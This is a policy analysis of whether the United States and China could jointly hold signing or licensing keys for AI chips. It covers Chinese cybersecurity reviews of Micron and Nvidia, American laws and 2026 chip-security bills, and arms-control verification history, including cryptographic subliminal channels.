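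China's Cybersecurity Law, passed in November 2016, gave security reviews of technology a firmer legal basis. Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, said that "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable" all meant the same thing. According to USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*, Zhao added that the requirements covered only products for critical information infrastructure that might affect national security, and were not trade barriers. Foreign companies were not convinced. If "indigenous" and "secure" mean the same thing, a foreign product is at a disadvantage however well it is made. Business groups also feared having to tell the authorities how their security products worked, the Macau Daily Times reported.

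The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (2021)* sets the current rules for these reviews. Operators of critical infrastructure must request a review before buying a product that could affect national security. Covered products include high-performance computers, servers and cloud services. Under Article 6, the supplier must promise not to illegally take users' data or control their equipment, and not to stop supply or necessary technical support without a justifiable reason. Under Article 10, reviewers consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt the supply.

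An AI chip that stopped working unless Washington renewed its license would raise almost all of these concerns. The wording leaves room for a treaty, because Article 6 forbids control only when it is illegal and interruptions only when they lack good reason. If China ratified a treaty allowing a restriction, a supplier could argue that the restriction was legal.

DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) explains that China's cybersecurity review rules call for a separate decision on each use of a product, so equipment approved for a factory might still be unacceptable in the electric grid. China could therefore allow governed chips in commercial data centers but keep them out of government and military ones. The United States would probably worry most about the excluded data centers.

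A separate state program, *xinchuang*, pushes government offices and state-owned companies to replace foreign processors, operating systems and office software with Chinese products. Because the program aims to replace foreign products, a foreign supplier can't meet its requirements by passing an inspection.

### The Micron case

On March 31, 2023, the CAC announced a review of products that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, sold in China. The notice, which DigiChina translated in full, mentioned supply chain security and hidden dangers in products but did not describe the dangers. Seven weeks later, according to Fortune (2023), the CAC said it had found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron. It did not publish a technical account of the risks. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis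 in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

Experts quoted in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the result an individual case that was not aimed at any country. While the review was under way, however, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, had suggested that the reason for it lay in Washington's repeated changes to its export rules, which had shaken the world's chip supply. On this view, Micron could have been a security risk even if its chips were flawless, because the US government might one day stop it from selling them.

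Many buyers went further than the order required. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, says even companies outside critical infrastructure became very cautious about Micron.

If China refused to sign a firmware update and explained as little as it did in the Micron case, American officials would not know whether its engineers had found a backdoor or its diplomats were seeking a concession. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring any state that refuses to sign to show the other side's engineers what it found. Both governments would be reluctant to do this, because their own hackers could use a flaw in the firmware.

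### The H20 summons

In 2025, the Trump administration effectively banned the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for the Chinese market, then reversed the ban in July. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors that their makers could activate with special signals. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems.

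Ten days later the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and submit supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). The CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, also mentioned the lawmakers. The regulator did not describe any test of an H20.

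Officially, Beijing was responding to American proposals for governing chips, not to anything found in a chip. The proposed location checks would have let Washington see where a chip was, which is closer to verification than to enforcement. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) listed both tracking and remote shutdown as dangers, so Beijing would not necessarily accept a function just because it only reports information about a chip.

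Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Even if this is true, Nvidia could add such a function later because it signs the chips' firmware. A scheme based on enforcement keys would also require Nvidia to build something close to what it said its chips did not have.

CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports that Chinese commentators described the summons as a sign of "zero tolerance" for backdoors. The legal threat was slight, however. Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not normally a penalty, and that Nvidia could be fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the violations at issue. The greater danger was a formal review like Micron's, which could have barred the H20 from much of the state sector.

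By August 12, 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China again told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists. Beijing had also accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law.

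### Beijing's response to the H200

Washington then offered a much better chip, the H200. After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the United States began considering applications case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff before going on to China, a route that would not have reassured a Chinese security official who feared tampering.

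Beijing held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that the company had yet to earn any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The policy softened in July, when the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). Analysts saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of chips for training frontier models while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

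The first H200 deliveries came in August under individual import licenses. Washington had apparently allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

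On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why. Beijing may have caused the halt, but Nvidia or Washington might also have had reasons to stop the shipments.

Beijing's restrictions left the chips in Hong Kong unused, at least for a time, when China's own AI companies were short of chips. The unused chips had about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate.

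### Security, industry and bargaining

Beijing might have restricted Nvidia's chips because it feared sabotage, wanted to help Huawei, or wanted concessions from Washington. Better inspection could make shared keys more acceptable to Beijing if its main concern was sabotage, but would not if it mainly wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

China's security fear is probably genuine. It goes back at least to the Snowden disclosures, well before China had a competitive AI chip to protect, and China's guidance against the H20 was strictest where sabotage or spying would do the most harm. The United States has also repeatedly cut off Chinese companies' access to its technology, which gives Chinese officials reason to consider dependence on American suppliers risky even if they never find a hidden kill switch.

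But security alone does not explain the H200 decisions very well. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation of Nvidia chips, and both run firmware that Nvidia signs. If Beijing had found a kill switch in the H20, it would be odd to let Alibaba and ByteDance train important models on the H200 a year later. The requirement to explain why a Chinese chip would not do is easier to understand as industrial policy, as is keeping most H200s abroad, where they take fewer sales from Huawei in the mainland. Keeping them abroad would protect mainland networks from a backdoor, but a remote shutdown would work just as well on a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia. Brady Wang, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, thought China would probably keep pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia could sell there.

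The argument that Beijing was bargaining rests mainly on timing. Beijing reviewed Micron after years of tightening American controls, and summoned Nvidia over the H20 during trade talks. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion thought that Beijing had pressured Nvidia to gain leverage over Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. This is plausible, though the discussion offers no inside account of Beijing's decisions. If Beijing had only been bargaining, it would also have had good reason to accept the H200s once Washington offered them, but it took only a small number.

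These motives can support one another. A backdoor warning gives a company a respectable reason to buy from Huawei, and each purchase makes China less vulnerable to an American cutoff. Negotiators would therefore need more than a technically perfect key. An agreement would also have to leave China free to replace Nvidia's chips with its own, as long as the replacements followed the same rules.

### Evidence that Beijing can compromise

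China has accepted foreign technology when it gained enough control over that technology. In 2017, Microsoft announced an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, developed with a state-owned electronics group. The edition let the government manage updates and use its own encryption algorithms. The following year, Apple moved the encryption keys for Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to China, where a Chinese company was taking over operation of the service.

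In both cases, a foreign company made concessions to enter the Chinese market. China gained more control, and the US government gained no new power over anything in China. The cases are good evidence that China will use foreign technology if it can supervise the updates or have the keys kept in China, but weak evidence that it would let the US government hold a second key.

China's official proposals on AI contain little about joint control of chip keys. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, supports testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping AI under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It contains no plan for verifying how countries use their chips. The document does not commit Beijing to accepting joint control, though a negotiator could argue that joint control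 is the opposite of a unilateral measure.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most respected computer scientists, joined other scientists from China and the West in calling for research into ways for states to verify claims about AI safety. They did so in a September 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which does not represent Chinese government policy.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, criticizes a draft American chip-control rule that the Trump administration withdrew in March. The rule would have required buyers of large numbers of chips to disclose what their data centers were for, who rented them and how their models were built. Yao and Li think it might also have let American officials enter data centers abroad, inspect the servers and read the operating logs. They argue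 that this would have violated the host countries' sovereignty and turned the data centers into something like an American "enclave".

They are equally critical of location checks, which would put foreign servers within reach of American regulators. They add that such checks would achieve little, because knowing where a chip is does not prevent someone in another country from renting it over the internet.

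Much of their complaint is about "one-way transparency", in which other countries disclose their secrets and the United States makes the rules. Giving Chinese inspectors the same rights in American data centers would address that complaint, but not the objection about sovereignty. The article does not consider a reciprocal system.

### Which arrangements Beijing might accept

Beijing would almost certainly reject a governance key held only by the United States. It objected publicly to location tracking when this was only a proposal, and its review rules treat foreign control and politically motivated interruptions as security risks. But Chinese companies already use some Nvidia chips whose firmware only Nvidia can sign, so Beijing will tolerate a limited number of chips with an American-held key when it badly needs the computing power, though it has been much less willing to let the country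 depend on them.

If operating licenses needed both states' signatures, Washington could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Licenses that either state could sign would remove that risk. Letting China sign for chips on its own soil while the United States observed would also remove it, and would most closely resemble how Apple's keys moved to China. Beijing would still have to accept an American observer, which neither the Microsoft nor the Apple case required.

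Jointly signed firmware updates look more promising, as long as old firmware keeps working. They would give Beijing a veto over Nvidia's updates, which it does not have now, and reading the source code before signing would fit its long-standing demands. But China's review process could delay updates for months. Under the *Cybersecurity Review Measures*, the CAC has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, 30 for the preliminary review and 15 for other agencies to comment, a total of 55 working days, or 11 weeks. If the agencies disagree, a special procedure can add another 90 working days, bringing the total to 29 weeks, and the CAC can extend that procedure in complicated cases.

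If firmware expired every three months, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, an uncontested Chinese cybersecurity review would finish about two weeks before the deadline, while a contested one would run almost four months past it. Thirteen agencies take part in the review system, including the Ministry of State Security and the State Cryptography Administration, so they could plausibly disagree. China could create a faster procedure for jointly signed updates, and the Micron review took only about seven weeks, but China's security agencies would probably want a role in any procedure.

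Verification-only keys would avoid the threat of a shutdown, but Beijing might still object to the reports. Article 10 lists the transfer of important data abroad among the risks reviewers consider, and in the H20 summons Beijing treated tracking as a danger in itself. Beijing would more readily accept reports that gave Washington only a "pass" or "fail", came from firmware that Chinese engineers had reviewed, and went in both directions. Continuous location data or detailed training logs would be much harder for it to accept.

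Monitoring devices built in China would best fit its record on foreign-controlled technology. Chinese engineers would control the design and supply, Chinese officials could read all the code, and the devices could be attached to both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips without giving anyone a new way to shut the chips down. They would also bring business to Chinese companies, which has been part of what "secure and controllable" means since the bank rules. Washington would then have the problem Beijing has with Nvidia, because it would rely on reports from equipment made by its rival. If each country manufactured its own devices to a common, open design of the kind Baker and colleagues recommend, Beijing would get most of the same advantages and Washington would have some reason to believe the reports.

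## American law and policy on giving China signing power

The United States has rules against foreign control of technology, and most of them name China. Congress and the agencies did not write them with shared chip keys in mind, so their effect depends on the details of the arrangement. A Chinese signature on firmware raises different questions for chips in Shanghai than for chips in Virginia.

### Rules that exclude Chinese control

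The best-known purchasing ban is Section 889 of the defense law for fiscal 2019. It stops federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. It also stops agencies from contracting with companies that rely on such equipment in their own systems, even if the companies use it only for work unrelated to the government.

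Section 889 probably would not bar a Chinese key, because a public key stored in an Nvidia chip is only a number and Huawei would not have made the chip. It could bar a Chinese-made monitoring device, because the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would plausibly count as telecommunications equipment. The law exempts equipment that cannot see or redirect users' data, but a tap has to see the data to work. If Microsoft let inspectors fit a Huawei tap in one of its commercial data centers, it could lose its federal contracts. The Director of National Intelligence can waive the ban for national security reasons. From December 2027, a later law will restrict federal purchases of electronics containing chips from SMIC and two Chinese memory makers. That restriction could also cover Chinese monitoring devices.

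In January 2025, the Commerce Department adopted a rule banning the sale of cars whose communication or self-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. Commerce feared that such companies could collect drivers' data or take control of cars remotely. The connected-vehicle rule applies only to vehicles, so it could not bar a chip key. But Commerce issued it under a general power to block information technology from foreign adversaries, and could use the same power to write a similar rule for data centers without asking Congress.

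Some details of the vehicle rule are more favorable to joint holding. The rule exempts firmware and most open-source software, and its test is based on who designed or supplied the code, regardless of who approved it. Firmware that Nvidia wrote and Beijing countersigned would still be American under that test. But Commerce's underlying concern was remote control, and a signer who could stop a data center would have a great deal of control over it.

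Export controls on technical data would affect the firmware review more than the key. China would create its own private key and share only the public half, so no American secret would leave the country. But a careful signer would want to read the code before approving it, and under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a Chinese official counts as an export even inside the United States. The Commerce Department could license these reviews, and the rules generally don't cover published designs such as Caliptra. The rules also include an exception for equipment sent to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The president could therefore remove this barrier without new legislation.

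The Pentagon's rules come closest to directly prohibiting the United States from giving China signing power. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the arrangement within days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said China would have no further involvement in the department's cloud services, and Congress banned access from China in its fiscal 2026 defense law.

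A lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover signatures, because a signer in Beijing would not need to log in to a Pentagon system. It's hard to imagine the Pentagon accepting that argument, and any realistic agreement would exclude military chips. The escorts also show how a second approval can fail. An American had to enter each command, but this gave little protection if the American could not judge the command. A government that countersigned firmware without enough skilled reviewers would have the same problem.

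### The Anthropic ruling

A federal appeals court has since accepted a broader version of the Pentagon's worry in a case that did not involve China. The AI company Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused such restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

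The ruling concerns one company's dealings with the Pentagon and does not bar a Chinese key. It also may not last. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But if an American supplier's continuing influence over its product can count as a security risk, a rival government's power to refuse updates surely can too.

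Beijing can use the same reasoning, because Nvidia's signing key gives the company continuing influence over the chips it sells. The American government has now successfully argued in court for much the same principle that Chinese regulators applied to the H20.

### What would take an act of Congress

The executive branch could grant export licenses, waive the telecommunications ban and write future Commerce rules so that they don't cover shared keys. Setting aside the Pentagon ban would be harder because it is a statute, and an agreement the president makes alone generally cannot override a statute. Overriding the ban would take a new law or a treaty, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

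Even a treaty might not settle how much power Beijing could exercise afterward. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions made by members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, after the United States joined were not binding law in American courts. This was partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. An American company whose chips stopped because Beijing had refused a license could make a similar argument. Its case against a Chinese veto over updates would be weaker, because no new rule could apply to its chips without an American signature.

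### Three chip bills in December 2026

Congress is moving toward tighter controls. Three measures were close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, when Senator Tim Scott approved them on December 3, 2026. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had not previously signaled support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed and that they expected to release the final text within days.

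The measures were not yet law on December 4. The House had passed its own version of the defense bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and both chambers still had to approve a common text. However, Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who thought the chip measures were more likely to pass after allegations that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang resigned as chief executive in November.

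The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Weaker chips such as the H200 would need individual licenses. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, break existing rules or help unauthorized users gain remote access. Faisal reports that Congress would then have 30 days to block a license. The provisions listed in July by the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, do not mention kill switches. The bill would still limit any bargain over keys, because until about mid-2028 Washington could not offer China Blackwell chips in return for accepting shared control of them, unless Congress made an exception.

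The **MATCH Act** would ban the sale of the most essential chipmaking equipment to China and other countries of concern, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. American allies would have 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML could still repair restricted machines in China with American permission. The act would not directly affect keys. It might slow the growth of China's supply of ungoverned chips, but it would also give Beijing another reason to avoid depending on American technology. In July, Beijing denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

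The Chip Security Act comes closest to creating a governance key. It is meant to detect smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates has supplied about a third of China's computing power. Lawmakers have weakened the bill considerably since introducing it. The table compares the original bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), with the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026.

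| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on exported chips within 180 days | A way to verify whether exported chips have been illegally diverted, within one year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Checking what a chip is computing | Commerce must study it | Not on the list of methods to study |
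| Altering chips that smugglers have obtained | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" | Not on the list of methods to study |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned by name | The text does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered, since the requirements apply to exports | Expressly excluded |

Under the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area.) A Chinese lawyer would probably notice that this clause does not forbid Commerce to require a kill switch, and that another clause leaves the department's other export control powers intact.

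The amendment also offers several ways to comply. Auditors could visit data centers periodically, an American company could certify that it still controlled its chips, or a chip could exchange signals with a trusted landmark server to show roughly where it was. The landmark method would give whoever verified the signals something like a verification-only key, while visits and certificates would need no key. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examined a similar text that a House committee approved in March. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, pointed out that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them, and that Commerce's register of exported chips is optional, although it could later help to verify a treaty.

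If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and put them into force by the end of 2027. Its first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and it would have up to two more years to require them.

The waiver clause in Huizenga's amendment allows for the possibility, also raised by the Chinese chip counts, that controls on American chips alone could drive buyers to ungoverned ones. Commerce could suspend the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its export powers could not deal with the supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

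### The industry's objections and Nvidia's private answer

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the mechanisms could give attackers a way in. It interpreted the original bill's study of modifying chips as covering slowdowns and kill switches. The June amendment responds by directing Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks and specifying that it need not require location checks that depend on physical changes to hardware.

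Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who leads the bill with Huizenga, said in November that Nvidia had privately been more confident about chip tracking than its trade association. He recalled that the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, but he said they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

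This is one supporter's memory of a conversation, but Nvidia's conduct makes it more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for American government audits. Joint holding of keys would require much more than tracking. A chip that can report its country might be unable to check a second government's signature, and a state would be better able than a smuggler to deceive the tracker.

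The industry has also lobbied against the measures. Nvidia tried in 2025 to have an earlier chip bill stripped from the defense package, and *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were trying to remove or soften the new provisions in September 2026. By the Senate hearing on December 3, Banks was complaining that Huang now claimed to support the legislation. If companies resist a tracker that only Washington would use, they would probably resist a Chinese key much harder, because customers outside China might refuse to buy chips that carried one.

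Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. It would be the closest American proposal yet to an enforcement key. Engineers would have to build much of what the two countries would need to hold licenses jointly, including a reliable way to issue them to huge numbers of chips. But an American authority would presumably hold the key, and Beijing has already objected to the idea of American remote shutdown. If Congress wanted to keep a joint arrangement possible, it could ask for hardware that, unlike Petrie's design, could accept a second signer later.

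### The case for reciprocity

The bills would help Washington find American chips but not Huawei's, and they would not limit what Beijing does with either. An American government that wanted China to restrain its own AI development would have to offer something in return. Yao and Li, the Fudan University scholars, objected to "one-way transparency", and the June amendment is a clear example because it provides for checks on chips abroad and expressly exempts chips in the United States. Beijing might not agree to restraint even if the United States reciprocated, but it looks very unlikely to agree otherwise.

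Supporters of sharing could also point out that a countersignature would let Beijing block an update but not install one. Microsoft's engineers in China had more access than that to the Pentagon's cloud, because they chose the commands that an escort typed in.

How much Washington would lose depends heavily on where the chips are. In China, the state can already cut a data center's power or seize its machines, so a veto over firmware would add little to its control over chips there. Washington would mainly lose the ability to have Nvidia send those chips an update that Beijing didn't want, such as a new location check. The Commerce Department could still refuse to export chips that lacked the check, but it could not add the check to exported chips without China's signature.

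A veto over chips in the United States would be much more harmful. American banks and cloud companies would be exposed while an urgent repair went through China's 11-week review, and Chinese officials would know exactly how they were vulnerable. The United States would also have more to lose because it has far more installed computing power than China.

American negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring China's signature only for the firmware of a small monitoring device. Nvidia could then repair everything else without China's approval, and a dispute over the device's firmware would not stop or endanger the data center. China would need assurance that the rest of the hardware could not feed the device false information.

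The table shows roughly what Washington would have to change for each kind of Chinese key. It leaves out military chips, which neither state is likely to include.

| What China's key could do | For chips in China | For chips in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Check reports, with no power over the chip | Export licenses, if Chinese engineers review controlled code | The same licenses, plus legal authority to make private companies send reports |
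| Block firmware updates | The same licenses, and Nvidia's consent or an order to share its signing authority | A new law or a treaty to impose the veto on private owners |
| Stop a chip by refusing its license | Little new law, since China already controls the site | A new law or a treaty, which owners could challenge in court |

Each chip would have to be configured for the rules that applied to it. Nvidia could sell separate versions, or the buyer could burn the right signers' keys into the chip's fuses on delivery, much as Caliptra lets an owner add its own keys. A chip smuggled from Virginia to Shanghai would keep its American settings.

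Many American politicians would reject the whole exchange because they want the United States to win the AI race. Banks said the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority", and Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, presented the Chip Security Act as part of "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). For a government with that goal, equal limits would mean giving up a lead. The argument for reciprocity works only if Washington fears an unrestrained race enough to accept limits on its own developers.

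A government that did fear it might begin with a Chinese countersignature for chips in China, the option that best fits existing American law. That would protect Beijing from a hostile update, and in return Washington could ask for reports from those chips and from Huawei's. Beijing would then have good reason to ask for similar reports from data centers in Virginia, and Washington would have to let a rival check American chips, even if it never gave that rival the power to stop them.

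## How arms inspectors learned to trust equipment supplied by a rival

If Chinese inspectors were to check chips in Virginia, one country would have to build their equipment and the other would have to trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they planned to monitor each other's missiles and nuclear tests. Specialists have since found good ways to protect the data such equipment sends, but have had less success proving that the equipment itself works as its builder claims.

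### What each side has to trust

Arms control specialists divide the problem into authentication and certification. In authentication, the inspecting state checks that a device reports accurately. In certification, the host checks that the device is safe to have on its territory and reveals nothing beyond what the agreement allows. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz 2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reduces both to one test, which is whether the device does everything the two sides agreed on and nothing else.

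Suppose the United States wants a power meter in a Chinese data center. The United States has to authenticate the meter, because Chinese engineers might alter it to report less electricity than the chips are using. China has to certify it, because the meter might contain a hidden radio or a way to damage the power supply. If the agreement is reciprocal, the roles reverse for a meter in a Virginia data center.

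Either side could easily trust a meter that it built and kept under its control. According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), each side also wants to be the last to handle the device, since whoever has it last could alter it after the other has finished checking. Buying a commercial meter doesn't avoid this problem. Brotz would treat a meter that the host bought and stored before the inspection as the host's own equipment.

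MacArthur and colleagues write that the host wants total confidence in certification, while the inspecting state needs only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. This difference makes sense because a host cannot take back a leaked secret, but inspectors can check a doubtful reading against other evidence. Either side can still veto a design it does not trust.

### Signed data from a seismometer

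Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on an early version of the problem. Under a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States would have wanted seismometers on Soviet soil to detect underground explosions. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes the proposed solution, a tamper-proof module in each seismometer that would sign every block of data with a private key. Soviet technicians could not replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day, because they could not produce a valid signature for the false record.

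The Soviet Union would have worried that the seismometers were also sending intelligence home, so it would have wanted to read everything they sent. In older cryptography, the same secret key both created a message and unlocked it, so a host that had the key in advance could forge messages. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the host would therefore receive each key only after the message had gone, and would have to trust the device until then. Public-key cryptography removed the delay by allowing the host to have a key that opened messages but could not create them, so it could read each message before passing it on.

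If the United States had kept a copy of the seismometer's private key, it could still have forged a record of a Soviet test, and no neutral country could have detected the forgery. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed chaining two or more signing systems, with each party contributing one. Each party would need to trust only its own system, and nobody could forge a report undetected unless every party cooperated.

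Two states could use the same method for reports about AI chips. A monitoring device could contain one signing module from each state, and a report would count only if it carried both signatures. A missing signature would raise suspicion but would not stop a chip, so neither state would have the veto that jointly signed licenses would give it. However, Simmons assumed that the sensor was accurate and considered only tampering with its data. If a chip's firmware miscounted its work, both modules would sign the false count even if neither was compromised.

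Test-ban monitoring later used signed data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), another Sandia paper, recommended public-key signatures at every critical station in the network for detecting nuclear tests. The stations also require signatures on some remote commands, such as a request to calibrate a sensor. Signed commands therefore already control equipment in many countries, but they affect only the monitoring station.

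### A hidden message inside a signature

Simmons found the flaw in this approach while studying a different proposal. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count Minuteman missiles spread among 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the plan was to move 100 missiles, along with dummy loads, between the silos. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was present and send a signed answer using a Soviet-built cryptographic module.

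Simmons realized that the signature could carry a second message. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos, since ten bits have 1,024 possible values. With that information, the Soviets could have found the missiles and targeted them in a first strike.

The simplest version hides a single bit. Suppose the module secretly has two private keys, A and B, and the same public key opens messages made with either. The module sends the message "no missile". American officials open it, see only the agreed words and let it through. Soviet officials, who know both private keys, can work out which one the module used. Key A might mean the silo is in the northern half of the field, and key B the southern half.

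Many signature schemes can hide much more than this because they use a fresh random number each time, so one message can have a huge number of valid signatures. A dishonest device can choose a meaningful number instead of a random one. Simmons showed how to do this with a scheme invented by Taher ElGamal, and small numbers are enough to illustrate it:

1. The public numbers are 23 and 5. The device's private key, *u*, is 3. It has to sign the message *m* = 16 and wants to hide the number *r* = 9.
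2. It calculates *x*, the remainder when 5⁹ is divided by 23, which is 11.
3. It finds a number *y* so that *u* × *x* + *r* × *y* leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 22. The answer is 3, because 3 × 11 + 9 × 3 = 60, which is 16 more than 44.
4. It sends the message, 16, with the signature (11, 3). Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is valid.
5. An accomplice who also knows the private key puts the other numbers into the same equation and finds that *r* is 9.

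With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. In a real scheme, the numbers are so large that the host cannot recover *r* or tell that the device chose it deliberately. Simmons showed that the hidden message could be as long as the visible one.

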